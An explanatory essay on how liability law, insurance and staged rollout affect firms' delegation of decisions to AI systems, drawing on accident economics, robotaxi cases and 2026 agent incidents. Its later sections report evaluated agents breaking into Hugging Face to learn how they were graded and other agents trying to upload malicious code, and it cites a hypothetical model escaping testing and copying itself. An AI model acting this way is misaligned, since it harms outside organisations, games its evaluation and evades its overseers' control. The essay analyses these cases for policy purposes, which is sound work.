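# Whether liability, insurance and staged rollout keep AI delegation in step with reliability

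## Delegation, reliability and who pays for errors

Companies, public bodies and individuals now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions that people used to make, such as whether to refund a customer, what to change in a program's code, or when a car should brake. The systems sometimes fail, and somebody bears the loss. One view, drawn from the economics of accident law, is that the risk largely corrects itself, because a firm that pays for its system's errors has good reason to delegate only the tasks the system does well enough, and to delegate more as systems improve. Critics doubt that firms do pay for these errors, or that they know how often their systems fail. The dispute centers on liability law, which makes injurers pay; insurance, which spreads the payment; and staged rollout, which expands a system's use step by step.

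### What the terms mean

Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act without a person checking each result, as when a company's chatbot answers customers and no employee reads the replies before they are sent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes the transfer of authority and accountability along with the task. Two of the many task characteristics it lists directly affect how much damage errors cause. These are verifiability, which is how hard it is to check the outcome, and reversibility, which is how far the outcome can be undone. A bad email draft can be discarded, but a financial trade or the deletion of a database may be irreversible.

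Reliability is how rarely a system fails at a given task under the conditions in which people use it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, adopts a similar definition from an international standard, under which a system is reliable if it performs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A system's reliability therefore depends on the task and the conditions. A failure rate measured on tidy test cases may not hold for customers who phrase their requests oddly.

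Average accuracy, the figure that most AI benchmarks report, doesn't show whether a system succeeds consistently on the same tasks. Suppose two systems each complete half of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same half, while the other succeeds or fails at random on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of outcome consistency on which the first system scores 1 and the second scores 0. A firm could delegate to the first system the half it gets right, but could delegate nothing to the second. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They keep the severity of harm out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would look respectable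 on average.

The developer is the company that builds an AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to work and chooses what to delegate to it. Legislators make roughly the same distinction. The EU's AI Act distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", and the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* exclude anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes from being a deployer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also treats a firm as a developer if it adapts an existing system so that the system influences decisions about jobs, loans or housing. One company can hold both roles, as a robotaxi operator does when its cars run on its own software.

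### When delegating pays

Suppose that delegating a task gains the deployer an amount *g*, after it has paid for the system and for its testing and monitoring. A failure does harm *L*. The deployer estimates that the system fails at a rate *q*, and it expects to pay a fraction *a* of the harm, which is its cost share. It does best for itself by delegating when

*g* > *a* × *q* × *L*

The right-hand side is the deployer's expected bill per task. Society's bill includes the whole of *L*, whoever ends up bearing it, and depends on the true failure rate *p*, whatever anyone believes about it. People as a group gain from the delegation only when

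*g* > *p* × *L*

This second condition is a per-task version of a standard result in the economics of accident law. As Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out, an activity is worth extending as long as the benefit of doing a little more of it covers the cost of care plus the accident losses still expected despite that care.

*L* counts only the harm beyond what the person replaced would have caused. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, put deaths in US vehicle collisions at about 40,000 a year and attribute most collisions to driver error. A robotaxi that crashed as often and as badly as the driver it replaced would add nothing to that toll. Because real tasks can fail mildly or disastrously, a full calculation would add up *p* × *L* over every size of failure. *g* is the whole gain, so if customers also benefit from a cheaper service,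 society can tolerate a somewhat higher failure rate than the deployer's own gain would justify.

If delegating a task saves $2 and a failure does $1 million of harm, a deployer that pays for all the harm gains from delegating only when the failure rate *q* is below $2 divided by $1 million, or 1 in 500,000. A deployer that expects to pay a tenth of the harm loses only $100,000 per failure, so it delegates at any rate below 1 in 50,000, which is ten times as high.

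Now suppose that the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and that the second deployer knows it. Each task causes $10 of expected harm, of which the deployer pays $1 and other people bear $9. The deployer gains $2 from the task, so it comes out $1 ahead. Its arithmetic is correct, but each task leaves society $8 worse off on average.

The optimistic argument therefore requires that *a* is near 1, that *q* is near *p*, and that the people who decide act on the comparison. (Errors could also cancel out. A deployer that pays for a tenth of the harm but thinks failures are ten times as common as they are will delegate the right amount, but this is not something to rely on.) *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the idealised world in which economists prove that liability produces the right precautions. In that world, everyone is rational and perfectly informed, markets do not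 fail, and the courts apply the law as intended. The argument's three premises are roughly what these assumptions amount to when applied to delegation.

The first premise is easiest to satisfy when the deployer harms itself. A firm whose agent wipes the firm's own database bears most of the loss without a court's involvement. The deployer bears the cost of harm to others only if the victims sue and win and it can pay. In Shavell's example, a victim who has lost $100 does not sue because suing would cost $200, even though the threat of a suit would have led the injurer to spend $1 on a precaution that cut the chance of the accident from certainty to 1 in 100. A firm with $100,000 in assets that causes $1 million of harm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Its cost share is at most a tenth, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. The remainder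 may fall on the developer, on customers or on strangers, and the part that falls on people who neither chose the delegation nor gain from it is externalised harm.

A deployer that pays for its errors in full can still misjudge how often they happen. If each failure costs $10 million and the deployer believes the failure rate is 1 in a million when it is actually 1 in 100,000, it expects failures to cost an average of $1 per task, but they cost $10. It is losing money on average, but it will typically see tens of thousands of good results before the first bad one. Tomašev and colleagues call the match between trust and actual capability "trust calibration", and they list the overconfidence of current AI models as one of the obstacles to it.

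The third premise concerns the people inside the organisation. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings may give little thought to a loss that would occur, if at all, after he has left. Trout lists such short-term incentives alongside optimism and overconfidence.

### Negligence, strict liability and the amount of delegation

Liability law affects *a*. Under negligence, an injurer pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Under strict liability, the injurer pays without proof of carelessness. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, which is Shavell's example.

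The choice between the rules matters because injurers affect accidents through both how carefully they act (care) and how much they do (activity). For a motorist, care includes driving speed, and activity includes miles driven. For a deployer, care includes testing, and activity includes the number of tasks delegated.

In theory, strict liability and negligence can both lead an injurer to take the best level of care. That level minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is what the injurer spends on care and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident that does harm *h*. Under strict liability, he chooses this level because he pays for both the care and the expected harm. Under negligence, he also chooses it if the courts set the required standard there, because meeting the standard costs him less than falling short and paying for the harm as well as his care.

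Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect the amount of activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates this with motorists and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who meets the standard of care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he will go for a drive on a whim even though the trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Competing taxi firms likewise leave the pedestrians' losses out of their fares, so passengers take more rides than they would at the full price, and careful drivers cause too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected losses and people take fewer rides.

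How much to delegate is largely a question of activity. If negligence law worked perfectly, a deployer that met the court's standard for testing and monitoring would have a cost share of zero for any remaining failures. It would then profit from delegating every task with a positive *g*, whatever the harm to others. So negligence law can lead deployers to take proper care and still leave the first premise false for the volume of delegation.

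One reply is that a court can treat the decision to delegate as careless in itself. Weil and colleagues note that users may be liable if they know, or should know, a system's limits and still deploy it in an unreasonably dangerous way. This covers the obvious cases, but it is much less clear that it covers a firm that goes from 10,000 delegated decisions a day to a million while monitoring them just as diligently. Shavell suggests that courts may leave the amount of activity out of the standard because they would struggle to work out the right amount, or even to observe the actual amount. Observing it may be easier with AI systems, since software can log every task, but working out the right amount is as hard as ever.

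The liability rule for AI errors is unsettled. US law makes sellers strictly liable for defective products, but according to *Operational Agency* (2026), courts often refuse to class software as a product, which pushes claimants towards negligence claims. A separate doctrine makes people strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. Shavell (2018) explains that it applies only if an activity is highly dangerous even with reasonable care and is also uncommon. He thinks the requirement that the activity be uncommon is a mistake. That requirement would also count against strict liability for AI delegation, which becomes more common every year. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a prominent group of scholars who want strict or product liability for AI harms, but defends a version of the fault-based approach.

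A statute can also directly reduce the deployer's share below 1. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado's new law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination claims. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

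### What insurance and staged rollout change

Under liability insurance, an insurer charges a premium and pays the damages that a policyholder owes. For an insured deployer, the premium replaces *a* × *q* × *L*. In Shavell's model, a fair premium equals the chance of an accident multiplied by the damages, so the insurer's estimate of the failure rate replaces the deployer's. Suppose again that the deployer in the $2 example pays for all harm and wrongly puts the rate at 1 in a million. An insurer that puts it at 1 in 100,000 will charge $10 per task, before its own costs, and the deployer will not delegate. Insurance can therefore correct *q*, but it cannot correct a low *a*, because the insurer covers only what the deployer would have owed. If courts would make the deployer pay only a tenth of the harm, the fair premium is $1 and the harmful delegation goes ahead.

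Insurance also creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else covers the loss. If the insurer can see how careful the policyholder is, it can preserve the incentive by setting the premium accordingly. If it can't, it usually leaves part of the loss uncovered, for instance through a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. Shavell concludes that insurance "translates and modifies, but does not eliminate" the incentive to take care. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, adds that insurers can monitor policyholders, make cover conditional on safety practices, or refuse it. Trout thinks insurers often find care harder to assess than activity, but a flat annual premium, unlike a per-task one, doesn't rise when the policyholder delegates another task.

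Staged rollout means widening a system's users, tasks or authority in steps, each conditional on results from the step before. Robotaxi companies began in limited service areas and, as Weil and colleagues describe, have been extending them. The aim is to bring *q* closer to *p* while *L* is small. Suppose a deployer lets a payments agent act alone only on transactions where a failure can cost at most $100. With the same $2 gain, delegation pays at any failure rate below 1 in 50, so it can still pay while the deployer is learning about the system, even if the deployer's estimate of the failure rate is badly wrong. Raising the limit to $1 million brings back the requirement of 1 in 500,000. A few thousand clean results on small payments are very weak evidence of a rate that low, and weaker still if the large payments are a different kind of task or the developer has since updated the model.

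## The argument that those who pay for AI errors delegate only what works

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most firms to show the caution that this arithmetic supports, largely because carelessness loses money. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy greatly but over decades. It mainly disputes the idea that AI will soon become a superintelligence beyond human control. The claim about incentives is spread across several passages, mostly on human control and accidents, but together they form a connected argument.

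### The argument step by step

The argument starts from profit. Narayanan and Kapoor write that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Even if no one sues, a company whose agent sends refunds to the wrong people has to recover the money, placate its customers and perhaps switch the agent off.

Firms therefore hand over authority gradually. On this view, a system has to perform reliably in less critical work long before it gets to make consequential decisions. In the paper's example, a robot's owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and the owner would shut it down and redesign it long before it could run a factory. The paper calls this sequence "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology", so on this view it should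 occur even where no law requires it.

Firms that want the savings of automation without the errors will also pay for ways to control it. The authors have in mind audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, circuit breakers that halt it at a set threshold, and permissions that limit it to the files and tools its task needs. These measures are cheaper than having an employee approve every action. They think such approval destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the employee starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. *Lab vs. Life*, a blogger's analysis of the essay, quotes one of the authors on the "strong business incentives against out-of-control AI" and on the innovation in control that he expects from the market.

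The essay gives regulation a smaller role. It argues that in many cases market forces will give developers and deployers an adequate incentive to prevent accidents, and that safety regulation should fill any gaps. But it also says that governments "can and must" regulate new high-consequence uses as they arise, and it endorses how regulators have held AI in aviation to existing safety standards.

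The remark about the rubber stamp counts against the argument, because it describes a market that rewards the less safe firm. The cheaper controls solve this problem only if they cost the firm less than it would otherwise pay for the errors they prevent. That depends, again, on the share of error costs the firm bears.

As evidence that firms are cautious, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. They found that most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a small set of variables, and that none use modern ones. They give safety as a major reason.

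Another of their examples, meant to explain why complex models spread slowly in medicine, points partly the other way. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tool look accurate in testing but couldn't help it predict sepsis before a physician suspected it. Hospitals were already using the tool when it failed, though physicians still made the decisions, so this was not full delegation. The hospitals wanted to avoid missing sepsis, but they lacked a good estimate of the tool's failure rate.

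Narayanan returned to reliability in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said it had improved by only five or ten percentage points over roughly 24 months of model releases. He concluded that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated, and doing high-stakes work. A firm that wants to automate a high-stakes task would therefore need software built for that task. He added that many companies that "hastily rushed" to automate business processes were discovering the limits, the costs and even legal liabilities, for example after an agent deleted production data. That supports the idea that firms pull back after errors. But it also means that some firms delegated first and learned what works by losing money, which is a weaker discipline than the one in the paperclip example.

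### Why paying for all the harm leads to the right amount of care

The economic theory behind this reasoning is much older than today's AI. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the sum of accident losses and the cost of avoiding them. If the law charges the losses to whoever can avoid them most cheaply, that party will prevent the accidents worth preventing and accept the rest. Shavell's formula for the best level of care formalizes this sum.

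Suppose an agent could fail in a given year and cause $100,000 of harm. Monitoring makes the failure less likely, but each extra $1,000 spent on it lowers the probability by less than the previous $1,000 did.

| Spending on monitoring | Chance of failure | Deployer's expected cost if it pays all the harm | Deployer's expected cost if it pays a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $2,500 |
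| $1,000 | 4% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | 2% | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | 1.5% | $4,500 | $3,375 |

A deployer that pays for all the harm spends $2,000 on care, which is also the best choice for society because the deployer's costs are the same as society's. A deployer that expects to pay for a quarter of the harm stops at $1,000, because the next $1,000 would prevent $2,000 of expected harm but save the deployer only $500 in damages. Even the efficient level of care leaves a 2% chance of failure, since reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

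As before, the result holds only if victims sue, the injurer can pay and acts on an accurate estimate of the risk, and courts that apply negligence set the right standard. It also requires that victims can trace the harm to the party that caused it, that damages equal the harm, and that the injurer knows how much each precaution would reduce the chance of an accident. Finally, it assumes that victims can do little to prevent the accident themselves. If they can do more, the law needs another rule to encourage them to take care, such as reduced damages for careless victims.

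Narayanan and Kapoor rely on lost business at least as much as on lawsuits. In his 1980 paper, Shavell also considers firms whose victims are their own customers. If customers can judge how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for a riskier one, and firms take proper care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a firm can't charge more for being careful, so the market gives it no incentive to take care. Narayanan and Kapoor write that consumers find product safety hard to assess. Lost business should therefore discipline deployers best where failures are public and easy to attribute to a particular deployer, as with car crashes.

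### Four self-driving companies

Self-driving cars are the essay's main example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies, find that market success "has been strongly correlated with safety", and say they think the link is causal.

Waymo, which began as a Google project, reportedly has a strong safety culture. The paper credits it with cautious deployment, voluntary transparency and the best safety outcomes of the four, and counts only Waymo as a success. Its cars have still had problems. In February 2023, one held up traffic on a San Francisco street because someone had not completely closed its back door, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

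Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), expanded more aggressively. In June 2022, according to IEEE Spectrum, one of its cars braked halfway through a left turn and an oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both vehicles. In March 2023 another ran into the back of an articulated bus because the software had estimated where the rear end was from the dimensions of a normal bus. Cruise cars also drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, but the company kept operating. Then, in October 2023, a human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. GM stopped funding the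 robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

Uber's self-driving unit had a "notoriously lax safety culture", according to the essay. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone, and it also blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in it as part of the deal.

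Tesla has sold driver assistance to ordinary car owners, who must supervise it and carry much of the responsibility when it fails. Critics accuse the company of using its customers as beta testers. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars were braking hard for no apparent reason. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system. Tesla had launched a robotaxi service in Austin two months earlier. The essay treats Tesla as an open case because nobody yet knows how much the company's attitude to safety will cost it.

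That leaves three companies whose fates count as settled in this argument. If one of the three had succeeded at random, it would have been the safest one time in three. Other companies also left the business without a safety scandal. Argo AI closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, though no fatal crash or lost permit had forced them to. Waymo had an early start and Alphabet's money. Better engineering would have made its cars both safer and more attractive to passengers, so safety and success could go together even if passengers and investors never rewarded safety itself. Uber sold its self-driving unit more than two and a half years after Herzberg's death, when the company was cutting its losses. Safety problems probably hurt both Uber and Cruise, but these cases can't show how much.

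Cruise is the clearest of them, and a regulator imposed much of the penalty. The essay calls the role of regulation in self-driving "small but helpful", but also says that the loss of Cruise's license was "a big part of the reason" it fell behind Waymo. These two judgments are hard to reconcile. Cruise had stayed on the road despite the crashes and blocked fire scenes of 2022 and early 2023. Compensation for one injured pedestrian would hardly have threatened a company into which GM had put billions of dollars. The suspension took away Cruise's right to carry passengers without a driver in California, so the company's loss from this one error far exceeded the harm the error did.

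A permit can therefore give a company a financial reason to be cautious even when damages alone would not. The paper describes the threat of losing a permit as a check on the companies, and its argument might be defended by counting that threat as part of the commercial environment. But a retailer with a chatbot, or a software firm with a coding agent, usually has no such permit to lose. The former NHTSA adviser argues more bluntly in IEEE Spectrum that without sufficient regulation and clear standards, self-driving companies will cut corners to reach the market quickly.

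### Where the authors expect markets to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as their own counterexample. Critics blame the algorithms that choose what appears in people's feeds, which are a kind of AI, for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the companies have arguably neglected safety, that competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on recommendations, and that regulators were slow to act. They point to two differences from transport. Transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the car's first decades people did not consider safety the manufacturer's job. A crash is also fairly easy to blame on a product, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds do. When nobody can prove who caused a harm, the cost share is close to zero under any liability rule. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble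 transport and others to resemble social media.

They also accept that companies may race to the bottom. Such races have been "extremely common", they write, and their American examples include steamboats in the nineteenth century, meatpacking and mining in the nineteenth and early twentieth, and garment factories and aviation in the early twentieth. In each industry, firms could push the cost of poor safety onto others. They reply that the remedy is well known. Regulators can inspect a firm's processes, make it liable for the outcomes, or require labels so that buyers know what they are getting, and the race ends once firms have to bear the cost of poor safety. The history supports the claim that regulation can end a race. It also suggests that markets often fail to discipline firms without regulation, which casts some doubt on the view that markets will usually provide an adequate incentive.

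*Lab vs. Life* raises the worry that bold early adopters might outcompete careful firms before anyone stops them, and mentions how Uber ignored taxi laws. It argues that each sector's regulators should deal with races in that sector. This works only if they act before the reckless firms have won.

The paper argues that there is no straightforward reason for countries to race each other at the expense of safety, because a government that neglects safety mostly hurts its own people. It compares AI with nuclear power, which provoked a backlash in many countries, rather than with nuclear weapons, and it leaves out military AI. The point about local harm fits robotaxis and hospital software well, but it fits an agent with internet access less well, since the agent's mistakes can harm a company anywhere in the world.

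The paper also concedes that a deployer might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data on a vast scale. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, because no company could pay for such a loss. The paper argues that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident, and that policy should favor decentralization and resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. But decentralization would take deliberate policy, since a company on its way to controlling every device has no commercial reason to stop.

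The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), an essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can do harm without going through an organisation's slow process of adopting a technology. Attackers also want the harm, so making errors expensive does not deter them.

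### Rapid adoption and the agent incidents of 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that regulators would probably have time to act. They wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation hindered it, but that the rate of adoption would need watching. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, first disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

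The remark has held up only in part. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan himself described the adoption of coding agents as particularly rapid, and an agent that can delete a company's production data is doing consequential work by any ordinary standard. He argued that software engineers remain in control and accountable for what they release, and that the slow reorganisation of work around AI has barely begun. Fast adoption of agents therefore need not mean fast delegation, but this does not excuse the firms that rushed to automate.

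The bigger surprise came from the developers' own tests. The original essay said that the risks of AI lie mainly in its deployment, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) repeated this. The guide also said that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alignment means making the model itself less likely to take harmful actions, and control means restraining it from outside. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other incidents came to light later, including one in which agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

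Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, and that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

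The admission about precautions matters most for the optimistic argument, which predicts that a firm with a lot to lose will pay for controls that already exist. OpenAI had its reputation and business customers to protect, but it did not use those controls. It may have expected most of the harm from a failure to fall on others, as it did here on Hugging Face. It may have thought a break-in very unlikely, or the staff who ran the evaluation may have had little reason to think about outsiders. Each explanation would mean that a different premise of the argument had failed, and we can't tell which from the incident alone.

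The authors' proposals address more than one of these possibilities. They now say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear, which would raise the cost share. The 2025 essay had listed liability, inspections and labels among several ways to end a race. The call for policymakers to clarify liability suggests that the authors do not think current rules clearly make developers pay. They also want research into better control methods, practical tools based on existing research, and organisational changes to make sure that companies use them.

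Narayanan and Kapoor still hold to their framework. They read the incidents as support for their view that problems show up gradually, because the behavior was discovered while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. They consider it an open question whether that reaction will change what the companies do, and they see this as a test of how useful the framework is.

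## Harms that fall on people outside the firm

Hugging Face had not chosen to run OpenAI's agents and stood to gain nothing from the evaluation that led them to break in. Cases like this are the hardest to reconcile with the first premise of the optimistic argument, that whoever delegates pays for the errors. Customers harmed by a firm's errors can take their business elsewhere, but a firm may lose nothing by harming people who aren't its customers unless the law makes it pay.

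### Customers and strangers

Suppose a service fails once in 1,000 uses and each failure costs the user $5,000, an expected loss of $5 per use. A customer who knows this will pay $5 less per use than for a service that never fails, so the firm gains from any fix that costs less than $5 per use. If each failure instead costs a passer-by $5,000, customers still pay the full price and the firm has no commercial reason to fix the fault.

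Trout calls harm to customers a product accident and harm to anyone else a non-product accident. Shavell's point that liability is less necessary when customers can judge the risk applies only to product accidents. In some later models that Trout reviews, firms can even take too much care to prevent product accidents, when rival products are so similar that a small safety advantage wins many customers.

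AI developers have a strong commercial reason to stop their models from making things up, because unreliable answers put customers off. Some, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have also promised to defend business customers against copyright claims. But a business can't easily judge a complex system that the developer keeps changing, and the contract may cap what the business can recover from the developer. If a chatbot slowly reinforces a user's delusions, the user may not notice the harm.

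Strangers have much less protection than customers. Trout's hypothetical example of a catastrophic non-product accident is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. He published it the year before the Hugging Face break-in, a far smaller accident of the same type. A model in testing may have no customers yet, in which case the firm has no sales to lose.

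Some harms give nobody a workable legal claim. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, cites AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. He also describes a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps weaker rivals catch up and pushes the leading companies to hurry. No court would make the first developer pay for an accident one of those companies then caused. Many governments are also immune from lawsuits, so an agency that delegates decisions to AI may owe nothing to the people it harms.

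### Losses larger than the firm

Even if a person harmed by the firm sues and wins, the firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages. A firm with $50 million can pay at most 5% of a $1 billion loss, so it has a financial reason to consider only that share. Suppose the loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, and a $200,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $25,000, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

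The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A safeguard that cut the $1 billion loss to $100 million would save the firm nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. Weil argues in the magazine Noema that a company already certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to care how much more harm it does.

A partial offset is that precautions cost less to a firm that would lose everything in an accident, because the victims would take the money anyway if the accident happened. But the discount is only as large as the chance of the accident. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, a dollar spent on precautions still costs the firm 99.9 cents on average.

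Trout asks whether frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, could pay $20 billion, which he takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Using figures from 2025, he thought that many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which might have to raise the money from nervous investors. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts its valuation in March 2026 at $852 billion.

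Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that companies being "judgment-proof", or unable to pay the full damages they owe, is not the main problem in the AI industry. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its current assets, and the simple model counts only the assets. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run his company differently if it had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition, and his conclusion depends on the size of the loss. A company that could pay at most $20 billion would take into account only 2% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe.

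### Developers' insurance and the claims against them

Insurance would pay for little of this. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another source told the newspaper that the true figure was "significantly lower", and PYMNTS reports that everyone familiar with the policy agreed it would not meet the potential losses. At the time, OpenAI faced copyright suits from authors and the New York Times that could cost it billions, and a suit from the family of a teenager who died by suicide.

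In July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's largest settlement, a copyright agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers. That is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. According to Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026), the payment is roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own money, though EconoFact notes that nobody outside the company knows how much. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurance vehicle that a company creates to cover its own risks. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry lacked the capacity to cover model providers.

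An uninsured company that pays a settlement from its own funds bears the whole cost, so a lack of insurance doesn't by itself lower its cost share or create moral hazard. But no insurer has checked its precautions, and if its money runs out, the remaining victims go unpaid.

The settlement also shows that strangers can make a developer pay. But the authors had unusual advantages: a list of the pirated books, a statute that set a minimum sum per work, and a class action that joined many small claims. They were also suing over the company's own use of pirated copies, so unlike most victims of an AI system's errors, they didn't have to prove what a model had done or why.

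### Competition and shared research

Even a company that pays for all the harm it does may spend too little on safety research, because its rivals can use the results for free. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would cut expected harm by $4 million at each of five companies. The project is worth $20 million to society, but the company that funds it saves only $4 million, so it won't go ahead alone. Making the company pay for a larger share of the harm it does cannot fix this, since it already pays for all of it. Weil recommends prizes and public subsidies for such research.

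Many AI start-ups lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Trout argues that their managers probably see falling behind competitors as a more pressing threat to the company than a rare accident. They will still pay for research that makes a product more reliable, because customers notice, but research on rare catastrophes brings in few sales. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) adds that one company's carelessness can weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful.

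The evidence that competition has made AI companies less careful is suggestive. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research deserved more priority. The researchers may be right, but people who study a subject often want more work on it, and the survey doesn't show that competition caused the shortfall. The press reports cover particular decisions and give little indication of how careful companies would have been with fewer rivals.

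Reputation has a similar weakness as an incentive to be careful, because companies in an industry partly share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. If a careless AI developer caused a comparable accident, its careful rivals would lose customers and face new rules too. The careless company would therefore bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, just as it may bear only part of the direct harm.

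### When agents entered other organisations' systems

Hugging Face had to investigate and contain the July 2026 break-in itself. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the company used an AI model to review more than 17,000 actions after commercial AI tools had refused to help. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power, rather than cash, so that developers and researchers could build better defences.

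Delangue also ruled out a lawsuit. The Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) reports that he told CNN his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long court battles with the largest AI developers. He described the talks with OpenAI as good. If OpenAI provides the computing power, it will have paid a large sum without a judgment against it. But because Hugging Face chose not to sue, OpenAI was left free to decide whether to provide it. Hugging Face is a well-known technology company, and OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible. A small business that couldn't tell whose agent had entered its systems would be in a much weaker position.

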